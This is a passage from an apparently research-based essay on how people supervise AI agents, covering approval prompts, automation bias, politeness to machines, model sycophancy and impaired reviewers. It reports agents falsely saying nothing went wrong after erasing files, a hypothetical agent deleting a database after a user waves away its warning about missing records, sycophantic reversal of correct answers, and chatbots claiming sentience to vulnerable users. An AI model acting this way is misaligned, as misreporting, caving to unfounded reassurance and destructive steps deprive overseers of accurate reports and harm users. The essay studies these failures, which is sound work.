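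These counts of causes come from reports that people chose to make public, so they don't show how often approval fails. A user who reads a prompt and prevents a deletion has no damage to report. Zhong and colleagues also attributed more of the reports to the model (168) and to the software that runs it (218) than to user review.

An uninformative prompt shows the command but not its effect. One of Zhong and colleagues' examples is "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. In another, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt showed a dense one-line script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. One of the answers also let the agent use the same kind of editing command from then on without asking.

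*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a conventional approval prompt as omitting the details passed to the command, the policy that applies, what the agent did earlier, and the combined consequence. The last two matter when each step is harmless alone but the steps together are not. Some prompts omit even the command. Wang and colleagues' survey of agent products found that, by default, ChatGPT Actions and the agent Manus request approval for an action without giving any context.

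These failures can be explained without habituation or automation bias. A fresh, sceptical user who reads "python3 setup.py" three times still does not learn what the script does. Reports of completed work have the same weakness. In the plugin case described earlier, the test that passed had used only a simulated program.

The agent's own account would not have helped in most of these cases either. In the incidents and demonstrated attacks where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68 per cent of the time and gave a false account of what had happened 11 per cent of the time. One agent erased a file and immediately reported that no problems had occurred.

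### Trials with wrong advice

To isolate the effect of trust, researchers need to study people who are paying attention to a machine that is wrong. Most of the recent trials are in medicine, because doctors make individual decisions that others can score. In these trials the machine gives advice about a patient rather than reporting its own state, but the doctor must similarly decide whether to accept a statement or check it.

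*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan. Forty-four physicians, who had all completed 20 hours of training that covered evaluating AI output critically, diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70 per cent did, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the group given correct advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

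The physicians saw only six cases in 75 minutes, so habituation is an unlikely explanation. The comparison group received correct advice rather than none, so the 14-point difference combines the harm done by wrong recommendations with the loss of help from right ones. The trial therefore does not establish that these physicians did worse than they would have done alone. In a later trial with 72 physicians, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, scores were 7.6 points higher when each recommendation came with a rating of its likely accuracy.

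In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin disease on their own. For each question, they then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. The system helped overall, raising accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

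The interesting cases are the 48 in which the physician had been right and the system was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of them, which is far from blind deference. What they thought of the sources made a large difference:

| Physician's view of the sources | Kept their correct answer | Gave it up |
|---|---|---|
| No source supported the wrong answer | 23 | 2 |
| At least one source supported it | 8 | 15 |

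The numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves. Those already inclined to agree with the system may have read its sources more generously, so trust may have partly produced the apparent support rather than resulted from it. Still, these physicians had looked at evidence before they deferred to the system. A user who opens the log attached to an agent's report and finds something that looks like confirmation may defer in the same way. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a related result from Jabbour and colleagues, in which visual explanations did not stop biased AI recommendations from lowering clinicians' accuracy.

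### Confident wording and long explanations

An agent that asks for confirmation also writes the report that the person uses to decide. Advani's study of customer-service agents found that confident closing language misled other language models, but left open whether it misleads people. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues partly answer this question in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). They showed 301 people in the United States answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was correct. Participants saw the model's explanation but not its internal confidence, the probability it assigned to the answer.

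People who read the models' ordinary explanations mostly overestimated how accurate the answers were. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, so the models had information about their own reliability that the explanations left out.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the explanations. Some opened with "I am sure", some with "I am somewhat sure" and some with "I am not sure", and each came in three lengths, the shortest with no reasons at all. They spread these versions evenly over the questions, so the wording was unrelated to whether the answer was right. People's belief in an answer closely followed how sure the wording sounded. It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from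 wrong ones (the AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for those without reasons).

Habituation would not predict any of this, because the wording could only affect participants who had read it. Following the model was also reasonable for them. On the multiple-choice questions, they picked the model's answer 82 per cent of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33 per cent of cases, while the model would have been right in 39 per cent. People with no independent knowledge of a subject can only judge the presentation, and a user asked whether an agent's internal condition is sound is in much the same position.

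The experiment used older models and general-knowledge questions. Current agents write longer and more polished reports, which on this evidence would make people more confident without making them better judges, though nobody in the experiment was supervising an agent. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate, so people can use expressions of doubt when they are informative.

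### A robot that had just gone wrong

If trust depends on a machine's record, a visible failure should weaken it. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested this with a robot that guided people out of a building. The robot first led each of the 26 participants to a meeting room, and for half of them it performed badly on the way. *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (Georgia Tech Research Institute, 2016) describes how the robot, controlled by a hidden researcher, went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one.

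The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked one they had come in by, and all 26 followed it.

In smaller follow-up tests, the robot stopped moving on the way to the meeting room, and an experimenter told participants it had broken down. They still followed it during the emergency. Only obvious errors during the emergency made people question its directions. Even then, when it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, most people did not leave the way they had come in, and some headed for the room although furniture blocked it.

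The test with the "broken down" robot is the closest this evidence comes to showing people overriding a warning. People learned that the system was faulty and relied on it a few minutes later. But the warning came from an experimenter, not the robot, and nobody asked the participants to decide whether the robot was fit to continue. They may also have assumed that someone had repaired it.

Other explanations don't involve trust. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several that the researchers considered: participants may have felt in no real danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought that the experiment required it. *The Development of Overtrust* notes that in the same team's earlier tests in virtual environments, people did not follow a robot that had performed badly. It suggests that feeling in danger may make people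 rely more on a machine, perhaps because they shift responsibility onto it. The evacuation result therefore suggests only that a bad record does not always make people cautious.

### Whether experts do better

The trials with physicians suggest that expertise may not stop people from approving without checking. This matters because a safety check might use experts rather than testers, students or members of the public. A study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, compared readers with different amounts of experience. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 images with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

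| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists read the image correctly more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got more than half of these images wrong. Moderately experienced radiologists did only about five percentage points better than the least experienced. The AI was wrong on 12 of 40 images, a higher error rate than anyone would accept in a real product, so the results do not predict how often radiologists go wrong in practice.

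*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) analysed 560 AI-assisted estimates by pathology experts of the share of tumour cells in a sample. In 38 of them, about 7 per cent, an expert replaced a correct judgment with the AI's wrong one, and in 29 an expert replaced a wrong judgment with the AI's correct one. The 7 per cent is much lower than the radiologists' rate, but the two are not directly comparable because it is a share of all the estimates, including those in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert. Time pressure did not make experts abandon correct judgments more often, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

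So expertise probably helps if it is expertise in the thing being judged. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree more often with incorrect AI output, and that people defer more when the output is harder to check. A radiologist can look at the image, and a software engineer can open a test log. When a chatbot reports that its own processing is sound, a user has nothing comparable to look at, and it is unclear what kind of expert would.

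Accountability is separate from expertise, and none of these experiments made participants answer for a bad outcome. Evidence from real work gives some reason to doubt that having something to lose is enough to make people check. Many of the people in Zhong and colleagues' reports lost their own files after switching the prompts off, and Claude Code's 97 per cent approval rate comes largely from people working on their own projects. Staff are also accountable for finishing on time, as the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* were. Approving an action helps with that immediately, while the harm it might cause is rare and comes later. Some people do refuse, and Anthropic drew its 52 real dangerous actions partly from sessions in which an employee had said no, but that collection can't show how many others approved.

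## People who reassure the system

A user can approve a system's all-clear with one click, without checking anything. Users can also easily dismiss a warning, even out of kindness, though this should be harder because they are letting the system continue despite a reported problem. For example, a chatbot may report that something could be distorting its answers, and the user may reply, without checking, that it is doing fine. This reassurance lets the system continue. If the system is a language model, the reassurance also becomes part of the text from which it produces its next self-report.

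### Questions that invite a kind answer

Reeves and Nass (1996) describe a social rule that people answer politely when the person asking is also the subject of the question. A reader would probably tell either of them that their book was fine, but might give someone else a less positive answer. The pressure to be polite is greater when the person asking has already given an opinion. For example, guests can't politely disagree with a host who says, "I think the soup turned out well, don't you?"

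When a system says "I think I am working normally, can you confirm?", the polite answer is to agree, which also lets the system continue. If it instead reports that it may be faulty and asks whether to go on, a habit of agreement would favour halting, because agreeing would mean accepting the fault. But people usually reassure someone who says "I think I did that badly", so the kind reply to a system's warning may be to contradict it.

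These are two separate social habits, and the best-known experiments on politeness to computers tested only agreement with a machine that had praised itself.

### The politeness experiment

Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) asked 30 people to work with a text-based computer and then rate its performance. The computer first tutored them on 20 facts about American culture, then gave them a 12-question test. It told everyone that they had answered the same eight questions correctly, and it praised its own performance as it went through the results, which made it clear that a favourable rating would be the polite answer. Some people then gave their ratings on the same computer, some on an identical one and some on paper.

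People who rated the computer they had worked with on that same computer gave more positive and less varied ratings than the others did. Nass and colleagues got the same result in a second study with 30 people and computers that spoke. The computer in the text version never called itself "I" or used language that suggested emotions, so it gave people little reason to worry about its feelings.

The groups contained only about ten people each, and the differences between them were implausibly large, from 1.07 to 2.06 standard deviations. Small groups make exaggerated estimates likely. With ten people in each of two groups, a difference has to reach about 0.94 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.3, a study of this size would usually not detect it, and any significant estimate would be at least three times too large.

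Later experiments used larger groups and a range of devices, with weaker results:

| Device that people rated | Participants | Were ratings higher when it asked about itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and websites | 72 | No for computers; moderately for websites |
| Life-sized virtual character | 63 | For competence, but not for friendliness or two other scales |
| Smartphone | 108 | Not compared with another unfamiliar phone; yes compared with the participant's own |
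| Humanoid robot | 107 | No |
| Desktop computer | 132 | No |
| Smart speaker | 100 | For friendliness and overall, but not for competence |

The robot gestured, nodded and told short stories about itself, which should have made people inclined to be polite to it. But the conversation lasted only about a minute and a half and went smoothly, so participants may have had no criticism to soften. The experiment was also too small to detect a modest effect reliably.

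The desktop experiment in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) is the closest repetition of the original. CASA stands for "computers are social actors", the theory that people automatically apply social rules to machines. The experiment followed the original scripts, including the computer's praise of itself. The average rating was 5.7 whether people answered on the same computer or a different one, while the original averages were 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on a different one. With groups of 74 and 58, this result rules out an effect close to the original size, but not a difference of up to about a third of a standard deviation. Heyselaar suggests that participants may have assumed the two computers were connected and been polite to both.

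Heyselaar's participants were 23 years old on average, which may matter. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that the effect is absent in adults aged 18 to 29 but present in older people, particularly those aged 43 to 51. The paper suggests that younger people have become used to social cues from computers. *Being a Nice Partner* (2021) found that, among users of conversational agents, the sense of being with someone was critical to accepting the technology only for older adults.

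Neither age nor familiarity accounts for all the results. Heyselaar proposes that people are polite mainly to new kinds of technology. That would fit the smart speaker result, since half of the participants in that experiment had never used a voice assistant, but they were also about 21 on average, younger than Heyselaar's participants. The humanoid robot was new to people too, and they gave it no special treatment. People are probably a little kinder to some devices that ask about themselves, but the experiments do not support a general rule that people adjust their answers to please machines.

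### Friendly is not the same as fit

The smart speaker experiment is the most useful of these for the check on reported states, because in one version the device said it might be at fault. In *Voice Assistants are Social Actors* (Schneider, 2022), an Amazon Echo asked each student 25 questions about university life. It then thanked the student, blamed them for inconsistent answers, or apologised that it might have misunderstood because its technology was not yet mature. Each student rated the device aloud when it asked, and again in writing on a separate computer.

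| What the device did | Friendliness, to the device | Friendliness, on the computer | Competence, to the device | Competence, on the computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanked the student | 5.35 | 4.96 | 5.32 | 4.99 |
| Apologised for a possible fault | 4.86 | 4.54 | 4.88 | 5.16 |
| Blamed the student | 4.51 | 3.94 | 4.72 | 4.69 |

On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated the device as friendlier when they answered it directly, even after it had blamed them. Their ratings of its competence showed no such difference overall. After the apology, they rated it as less competent when they answered it directly, though Schneider found no reliable interaction between the feedback and where they gave the rating.

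Students could be pleasant to a device that had admitted a possible fault without exaggerating how well it worked. This is mildly reassuring, because a confirmation is a judgment about competence. However, the students always spoke first and wrote second, so the difference in friendliness could have come from the order or from speaking aloud. A rating also has no consequences, whereas someone who tells an agent to stop may have to finish the job themselves. The results for the virtual character in the earlier table showed the opposite pattern, with an effect on competence but not on friendliness.

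People might be more polite to chatbots than to desktop computers, because chatbots write much as people do. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people deferred to an interviewer, or tried to appease it, more when they believed it was human than when they believed it was a computer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still uses the older theory, CASA, as its starting point for discussing etiquette between people and language models.

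Everyday conversations contain little obvious deference. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), which covers 250,000 conversations, classified users' tone as 81.5 per cent blunt, 5.6 per cent polite and 0.4 per cent deferential. But these labels describe how users phrased their messages, and a blunt user can still be too quick to reassure the system, for example by writing "It's fine, keep going".

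Asking for the confirmation through a separate channel would remove any pressure to be polite to the agent directly. On this evidence, that might make little difference to most young users. It would also not change how the answer affects the agent.

### Reassurance as an input

A language model produces each reply from the conversation so far, so a user's "you're fine" can change what it reports next. Researchers call a model's tendency to adopt a user's view, even a wrong one, sycophancy. Pressing P on a Therac-25, by contrast, did not make the machine classify its dose reading as normal.

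Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured how much a single line from a user changes a model's answer. They replayed a question and the model's answer, added one line from the user, and asked for the answer again. They also ran the same replay without the line, so they could subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. The study covered eleven commercial models and about 760,000 replays.

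Their main set of questions consisted of 240 short moral stories, in which the model judged whether an action was wrong or acceptable. In some replays the user asserted the opposite verdict, and in others the user questioned the answer without offering another. For four of the models, the line raised the chance of a changed verdict by this many percentage points:

| Model | User fairly confidently asserts the opposite | User mildly questions the answer |
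|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Claude Opus 5 did not give way to either an opposing opinion or a bare challenge. Across the ten models in the main comparison, how easily a model gave way to one had almost no relationship to how easily it gave way to the other. This matters for anyone testing an agent before relying on its warnings. An agent that stands by a warning when asked "Are you sure?" might still drop it when told "You're working fine," which contradicts the warning instead of just questioning it.

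An opposing opinion moved the models most when they were unsure. Huang and Zhang had first asked each model every question 21 times to see how evenly its answers split. The opinion's effect was about 40 percentage points larger on questions that split a model's answers than on questions it always answered the same way. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect reached 91.7 points on the ten questions closest to an even split. The same opinion still moved it by 17.5 points on the questions it had answered identically every time.

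Someone who is unsure about a moral question can reasonably give way to another person's view, but a user who has not opened the log adds no evidence about whether the agent is faulty. The concept-injection experiments also showed that models detect trouble in themselves only weakly, so a model that correctly warns of an internal fault may often have been almost as likely to report none. If the results carry over, these are the warnings that reassurance would most easily remove.

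Huang and Zhang found that including a model's reasoning with its answer, rather than giving the verdict alone, reduced the effect of an opposing opinion by only 3.1 points on average. Much of that benefit remained when they replaced the reasoning with filler of the same length that claimed careful thought but gave no argument. So including reasons with a warning may help the person judge it, but would not necessarily make the model much harder to talk out of it.

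A user's agreement can also be a problem. When the replayed answer was one the model had given in only a minority of its attempts, the model tended to return to its usual verdict when asked again. In eight of the ten models, a line of support from the user made this less likely. If agents show a similar effect, one that would normally report a fault but happened to miss it once might be less likely to notice it on a second look after the user had agreed that everything was fine.

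Huang and Zhang also found that when they required a yes-or-no answer, pressure from the user shifted the models towards "no", even when the question was reversed. A "no" means all is well if the system was asked "Is anything wrong?", but it signals a problem if the system was asked "Are you working normally?" A user who reassures an agent and then asks whether anything is wrong may therefore be encouraging an all-clear through both the reassurance and the wording of the question.

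### Whether pressure corrects mistakes

Huang and Zhang did not treat any verdict on the moral stories as correct, so those results show how often verdicts changed but not whether they improved. They also used arithmetic problems, which have known answers. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any new work. Counting only how often answers changed would make these models look equally sycophantic, although pressure made one of them more accurate.

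*Not One Belief* (2026), a study of conversational question answering, is less encouraging about the chance of correction. Challenges that contained no new information led models to give up correct answers but did not fix wrong ones. Asking the question again did not fix the wrong answers either. The paper cites earlier work in which asking "Are you sure?" made models change their answers and lowered their accuracy.

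The two studies are compatible if what matters is whether the model does new work. An agent that reruns its tests when a user doubts it may learn something, but one that only rewrites its answer has no new information. "Run the failing test again and show me the output" is therefore a much better reply than "Are you sure?" or "You're fine."

Politeness probably matters less than what the user asserts. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* cites one study in which impolite prompts tended to worsen performance on English, Chinese and Japanese tasks, and another in which blunt and rude prompts slightly outperformed polite ones for GPT-4o. These mixed results give users who want an honest warning no clear reason to be rude.

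Neither Huang and Zhang nor *Not One Belief* tested a model that had reported a fault in itself, so their rates don't measure the share of true warnings that reassurance would remove. An agent also has access to logs and test results that a model answering a moral question lacks. This could make its warnings more resistant to reassurance if it rechecks the logs and results.

### How a justified warning disappears

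Suppose an agent is moving 40,000 customer records to a new database and will delete the old one when it finishes. It tells the user that 312 records are missing from the new database and that it may have misread one of the file formats, and it asks for confirmation before going further. The user is late for a meeting and replies, "You've done great so far. Those are probably duplicates, so carry on." The agent answers that duplicates would explain the difference, reports that the move is complete, and deletes the old database.

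The user had no information about the 312 records that the agent lacked. The user's "probably duplicates" was a guess, and the agent could have tested it by listing the missing records. But once the agent repeated the guess, it looked like a finding. A manager who read only the final report would see a completed job and a sensible explanation for a small discrepancy, with no sign that the agent had been in doubt.

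The user may not realise what happened either. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) studied people discussing their opinions with a chatbot whose stated opinion moved towards theirs. Participants noticed some of this shift, but much less than the researchers measured. Someone who has talked an agent out of a warning could similarly believe that it reconsidered and reached the same conclusion independently.

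Pressing P on a Therac-25 overrode one pause, and the machine could pause again if it detected another fault. Reassuring a language model may also make it less likely to warn about the same fault later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has five more opportunities to report a fault and a 50 per cent chance of doing so each time. If the opportunities are independent, the chance that it never reports the fault is about 3 per cent. If the earlier reassurance cuts its chance of reporting to 10 per cent each time, that figure rises to 59 per cent. The break-even rate calculated earlier for overriding true warnings covers only a single decision, so it doesn't include this added risk.

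### When the system seems distressed

People have another motive to answer kindly when a robot objects to being switched off or an agent writes that it is afraid. How sympathy affects their decision depends on what the distress is about. If a robot pleads to stay on, a sympathetic person may be inclined to leave it running, even with good evidence of a fault. If an agent writes that the task itself is causing it distress, the person may want to let it stop, and the likely mistake is a needless halt.

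An anxious warning is harder to classify. If an agent writes, "I'm frightened that I've damaged your files," a user who wants to comfort it may reply that it has nothing to worry about, which also lets it continue working. A user who takes the warning seriously would stop the work and check the files. Sympathy could lead to either response, but comforting the agent is quicker and doesn't require checking the files.

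The emotional part of the message is also poor evidence about the fault. Nobody could verify the panic that Replit's agent reported, and Ferrara's models rarely named the "pain" pattern that was changing their behaviour. Neither a distressed report nor a calm one, then, shows whether anything is wrong. Someone who feels sorry for the agent can still answer kindly, as Schneider's students did, and keep it halted while they check the files.

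## People who are unfit to judge

A user who opens the log every time and doesn't want to spare an agent's feelings can still give a worthless confirmation if they have hardly slept for a week. For this check, a person is impaired if they can't take in the evidence, or can't tell that they can't. Being unable to tell is usually more dangerous, because an engineer who doesn't know they are too tired to read a test log will read it, miss the failure and approve, instead of leaving the agent halted until morning.

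Acute mental illness can also make a user unfit to judge an agent's state. DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, defines delusions as fixed beliefs that conflicting evidence does not change, according to the review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. A user with a delusion about an agent might therefore understand its log and still give the same answer.

### The person's own self-report

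Anyone who answers a confirmation prompt also implicitly reports that they are fit to answer. This self-report also has a hit rate, which is the share of unfit people who realise they are unfit and decline to answer.

Relying on people to withdraw when they are unfit to judge achieves little unless most of them can tell that they are unfit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of the 100 people who review an agent's work at night are unfit. Fit reviewers stop 60 per cent of false all-clears and unfit ones stop 20 per cent, so together they stop 52 per cent. If a quarter of the unfit reviewers notice and hand over to someone fit, the figure rises only to 54 per cent. If all of them do, it rises to 60 per cent.

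### Sleep loss

In a two-week laboratory experiment, researchers allowed 48 healthy adults aged 21 to 38 8, 6 or 4 hours in bed a night, or kept them awake for three nights. Those limited to 4 or 6 hours got steadily worse at every cognitive task, and ended up as impaired as people who had gone up to two nights without sleep. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose sharply at first but only slightly after that, and the researchers concluded that these participants were largely unaware of how much worse they were getting.

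The ratings also failed to distinguish reliably between the 4-hour and 6-hour groups. In the researchers' model, lapses of attention increased almost in proportion to the total time people had spent awake beyond 15.84 hours a day. If participants slept the whole time they were in bed, two weeks of 6-hour nights add up to about 30 extra hours awake, and two weeks of 4-hour nights to about 58. The model implies that sleep loss caused nearly twice as many lapses in the 4-hour group, but a manager who asked both groups how sleepy they felt could easily have missed the difference.

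Other experiments found broadly similar effects on performance. *Patterns of performance degradation and restoration during sleep restriction and subsequent recovery* (2003) studied 66 volunteers who spent 3 to 9 hours a night in bed for a week. In the 3-hour group, lapses (responses slower than half a second) increased steadily through the week.

The evidence on felt sleepiness is less consistent. *Differential Kinetics in Alteration and Recovery of Cognitive Processes* found the same levelling off in young men, whose average score on a nine-point sleepiness scale rose from 3.22 before the short nights to 4.66 after four of them, and to only 4.73 after seven. Their morning ratings rose significantly, but their evening ratings did not. But *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction* describes an earlier experiment with seven 5-hour nights in which felt sleepiness kept increasing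 as performance declined. Banks, Van Dongen and colleagues found that after five 4-hour nights, ten hours in bed did not fully return performance or felt sleepiness to normal, so people could still partly tell that they had not recovered.

People who are short of sleep generally notice that they are tired but are poor at judging how impaired they have become. An engineer in the second week of a difficult system migration may feel no worse than on the fourth day and assume they have adapted. No one in these experiments had to check a machine's report, so the results can't show how many more faults such an engineer would miss.

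### Alcohol

Alcohol is easier to study in this way because a breath test gives a number to compare with the person's guess. *Machine learning prediction of blood alcohol concentration* analysed 443,262 readings from 26,646 users of a breathalyser connected to a phone app. The app invited users to guess their result before they blew, and their guesses were too low by an average of 0.037 grams per decilitre, nearly half the common legal driving limit of 0.08. The users owned a breathalyser and chose to use it, so they may not be typical drinkers. But they also saw the correct answer after every guess, which should have helped them guess accurately.

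The more people drink, the more they tend to underestimate how drunk they are. In the SAFE trial, reported in *The hazardous (mis)perception of Self-estimated Alcohol intoxication and Fitness to drivE*, volunteers drank beer or wine on two study days and estimated their own breath alcohol. They tended to underestimate it, and the gap widened as the true level rose. *Recognising intoxication in healthcare*, a review, reports that people tend to overestimate their level below 0.08 per cent, judge it reasonably well up to about 0.15 per cent, and underestimate it beyond that. The sources disagree about moderate drinking, but both indicate that very drunk people underestimate how drunk they are. The review also reports that people stop feeling any drunker while their blood alcohol is still rising, much as felt sleepiness levelled off in the sleep experiments.

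Evidence is mixed on whether people who misjudge their alcohol level can still notice that they are doing a task badly. *Effects of alcohol intoxication on driving performance, confidence in driving ability* summarises earlier work in which drivers at 0.05 per cent could not accurately judge changes in their own driving, while drivers at 0.081 to 0.09 per cent recognised that they were impaired, but not when they had to do a second task at the same time. This matters for people who supervise agents, because many of them are doing something else when a confirmation prompt arrives. *Development of the DADSS Breath Alcohol Sensor System for Automobiles*, which describes tests of a car-mounted breath sensor, reports that people over the 0.08 limit were unaware of it and often said they would feel comfortable driving.

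Asking someone else to judge may not help much. The review of intoxication in healthcare found that clinicians usually recognise extreme intoxication but struggle to recognise low and moderate levels, and sometimes take sober people for drunk. More experienced clinicians do not seem to be more accurate, and a heavy drinker can appear only mildly affected when dangerously intoxicated. An agent that receives a typed "yes" has almost no evidence to judge from, because it cannot see or hear the person as a clinician can.

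### When a car asks its driver to take over

Conditionally automated driving, or level 3 automation, is the closest tested case to an impaired person answering a machine's report about itself. The car drives itself and the driver need not watch the road, but when the system reports that it has reached its limit, the driver must take over. Researchers have tested this with drowsy and intoxicated drivers in several ways:

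- Weinbeer, Baur and colleagues, in *Highly automated driving*, drove 31 Audi employees along a German motorway. Each sat at a dummy steering wheel and pedals while a person behind a curtain drove the car. Two observers in the back rated the participant's drowsiness and triggered the request at set levels.
- UDV's *Tiredness and level 3*, a 2017 report from the German insurers' accident research body, tested 60 people in a simulator. Half of them had slept for about five hours the night before. Half of each group had automation, which asked them to take over when heavy rain interfered with the sensors. Five seconds later, the vehicle in front braked hard.
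- Wu, Kihara and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationship Between Drowsiness Level and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving*, tested 40 people repeatedly and compared their takeovers at different levels of drowsiness.
- An experiment on alcohol put 36 drivers in a simulator with a placebo or with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.05 or 0.08 per cent.

| Driver's condition | How fast they responded | How well they acted |
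|---|---|---|
| Extremely drowsy (Weinbeer and colleagues) | Hands on the wheel after 1.49 seconds, against 1.74 when alert; not a significant difference | Not measured |
| Moderately tired (UDV) | 90 per cent had switched the automation off after 6 to 7 seconds | Took 12 to 15 seconds to check the mirror and speedometer; later driving not clearly worse |
| Moderately drowsy (Wu and colleagues) | Quickly | Worse, apparently because they gave priority to speed |
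| Highly drowsy (Wu and colleagues) | Significantly more slowly | Smaller safety margin |
| 0.05 per cent alcohol | No clear delay | Slight impairments on a few measures |
| 0.08 per cent alcohol | More slowly | Worse steering and worse control of speed and distance |

A fast response does not prove that a driver is fit. The extremely drowsy drivers on the motorway had been closing their eyes for four seconds or more, or falling asleep, yet all reacted to the request. The comparison of hands-on times came from only nine people, who had already responded to the same request when less drowsy. Practice may have helped them, although a comparison with a second group found no sign of this. Some drivers made a startled sound at the request when drowsy, but none did when alert. Weinbeer and colleagues therefore warn that fast reactions may not be safe.

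In UDV's simulator tests, moderately tired drivers looked at the road within about a second and had their hands and feet in place after three or four. But many switched off the automation and took control several seconds before they had checked the mirror and the speedometer. Drivers who had been driving manually all along made these checks up to six seconds sooner. Many systems for approving an agent's work record only the approval click, which corresponds to switching off the automation, and not whether the person opened the log, which corresponds to checking the mirror.

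Automation may also cause some of the impairment. About half of UDV's well-rested drivers who used automation were moderately tired after 35 minutes, whereas those who drove manually showed few signs of tiredness even after an hour. A test-track experiment that recorded the brain activity of 23 adults found that they were sleepier in level 3 driving than in level 2, where the driver has to keep watching. Nobody appears to have tested whether waiting an hour for an agent's questions has the same effect. The effect may be weaker, because UDV's drivers had nothing else to do, while most people can do other work while an agent runs.

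People who have just woken up may also be unfit to judge, because sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 30 minutes. *Sleep inertia in automated driving* tested 31 drivers in the first ten minutes after sleep and found that they were worse at keeping to their lane and holding a steady speed. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, drivers could sleep in a simulated car that gave them 30 seconds' warning before handing over control. Thirty seconds is long enough to take hold of the wheel but may be far too short to become fully alert. An engineer woken by phone at three in the morning with an agent's warning could likewise be able to answer within a minute but unfit to judge for much longer.

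The literature review *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving* notes that few studies have tested takeovers on real roads, that most use a single scenario, and that they do not explain how drowsiness affects performance. The researchers in these studies decided when the car would ask for a takeover, so its report that it needed a driver was always justified. Participants had to respond to the report but not decide whether to believe it.

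### Impaired people and AI agents

No published study appears to have tested how well tired, intoxicated or acutely ill people supervise an AI agent. In other settings, impaired people often underestimate their impairment, and they can respond quickly without understanding the situation. Both findings probably apply to supervising an agent too, because they depend on the person rather than the machine. The times in seconds from driving studies do not apply, since an agent waiting for approval can usually wait longer than a car approaching heavy rain.

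It is harder to predict how impairment would change the answers themselves. Lapses of attention should make people worse at catching false all-clears, but could make them override true warnings either more or less often. Alcohol tends to make people take more risks, so a drunk user might be more willing to tell the agent to carry on. A tired user who wants to get to bed might do the same, or might leave the agent halted.

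### Users who affirm a chatbot's claims about itself

A chatbot may also report that it is conscious, has awakened or loves the user. A user in a delusional or manic state may affirm such a claim with complete conviction, and the affirmation, like any reassurance, may influence what the chatbot reports next.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from using chatbots, or whose families had. A language model classified each of the 391,562 messages using categories the researchers had developed. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in all but one log the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. It did so in 21.2 per cent of its messages.

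One user asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality, then pasted the message into several conversations and kept refining it. The chatbot later reported that the message had caused "emergent behavior" and said the user had built a kind of scaffolding for consciousness. The user could take this report as evidence that the ritual worked, even though it was prompted by text the user had supplied.

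The totals show the same pattern. The chatbot was 2.3 times as likely as usual to claim or imply sentience within three messages of a user treating it as a person, and 3.9 times as likely within three messages of a user expressing romantic interest. Conversations also tended to continue for over 50 per cent more messages after the chatbot presented itself as sentient than after other messages.

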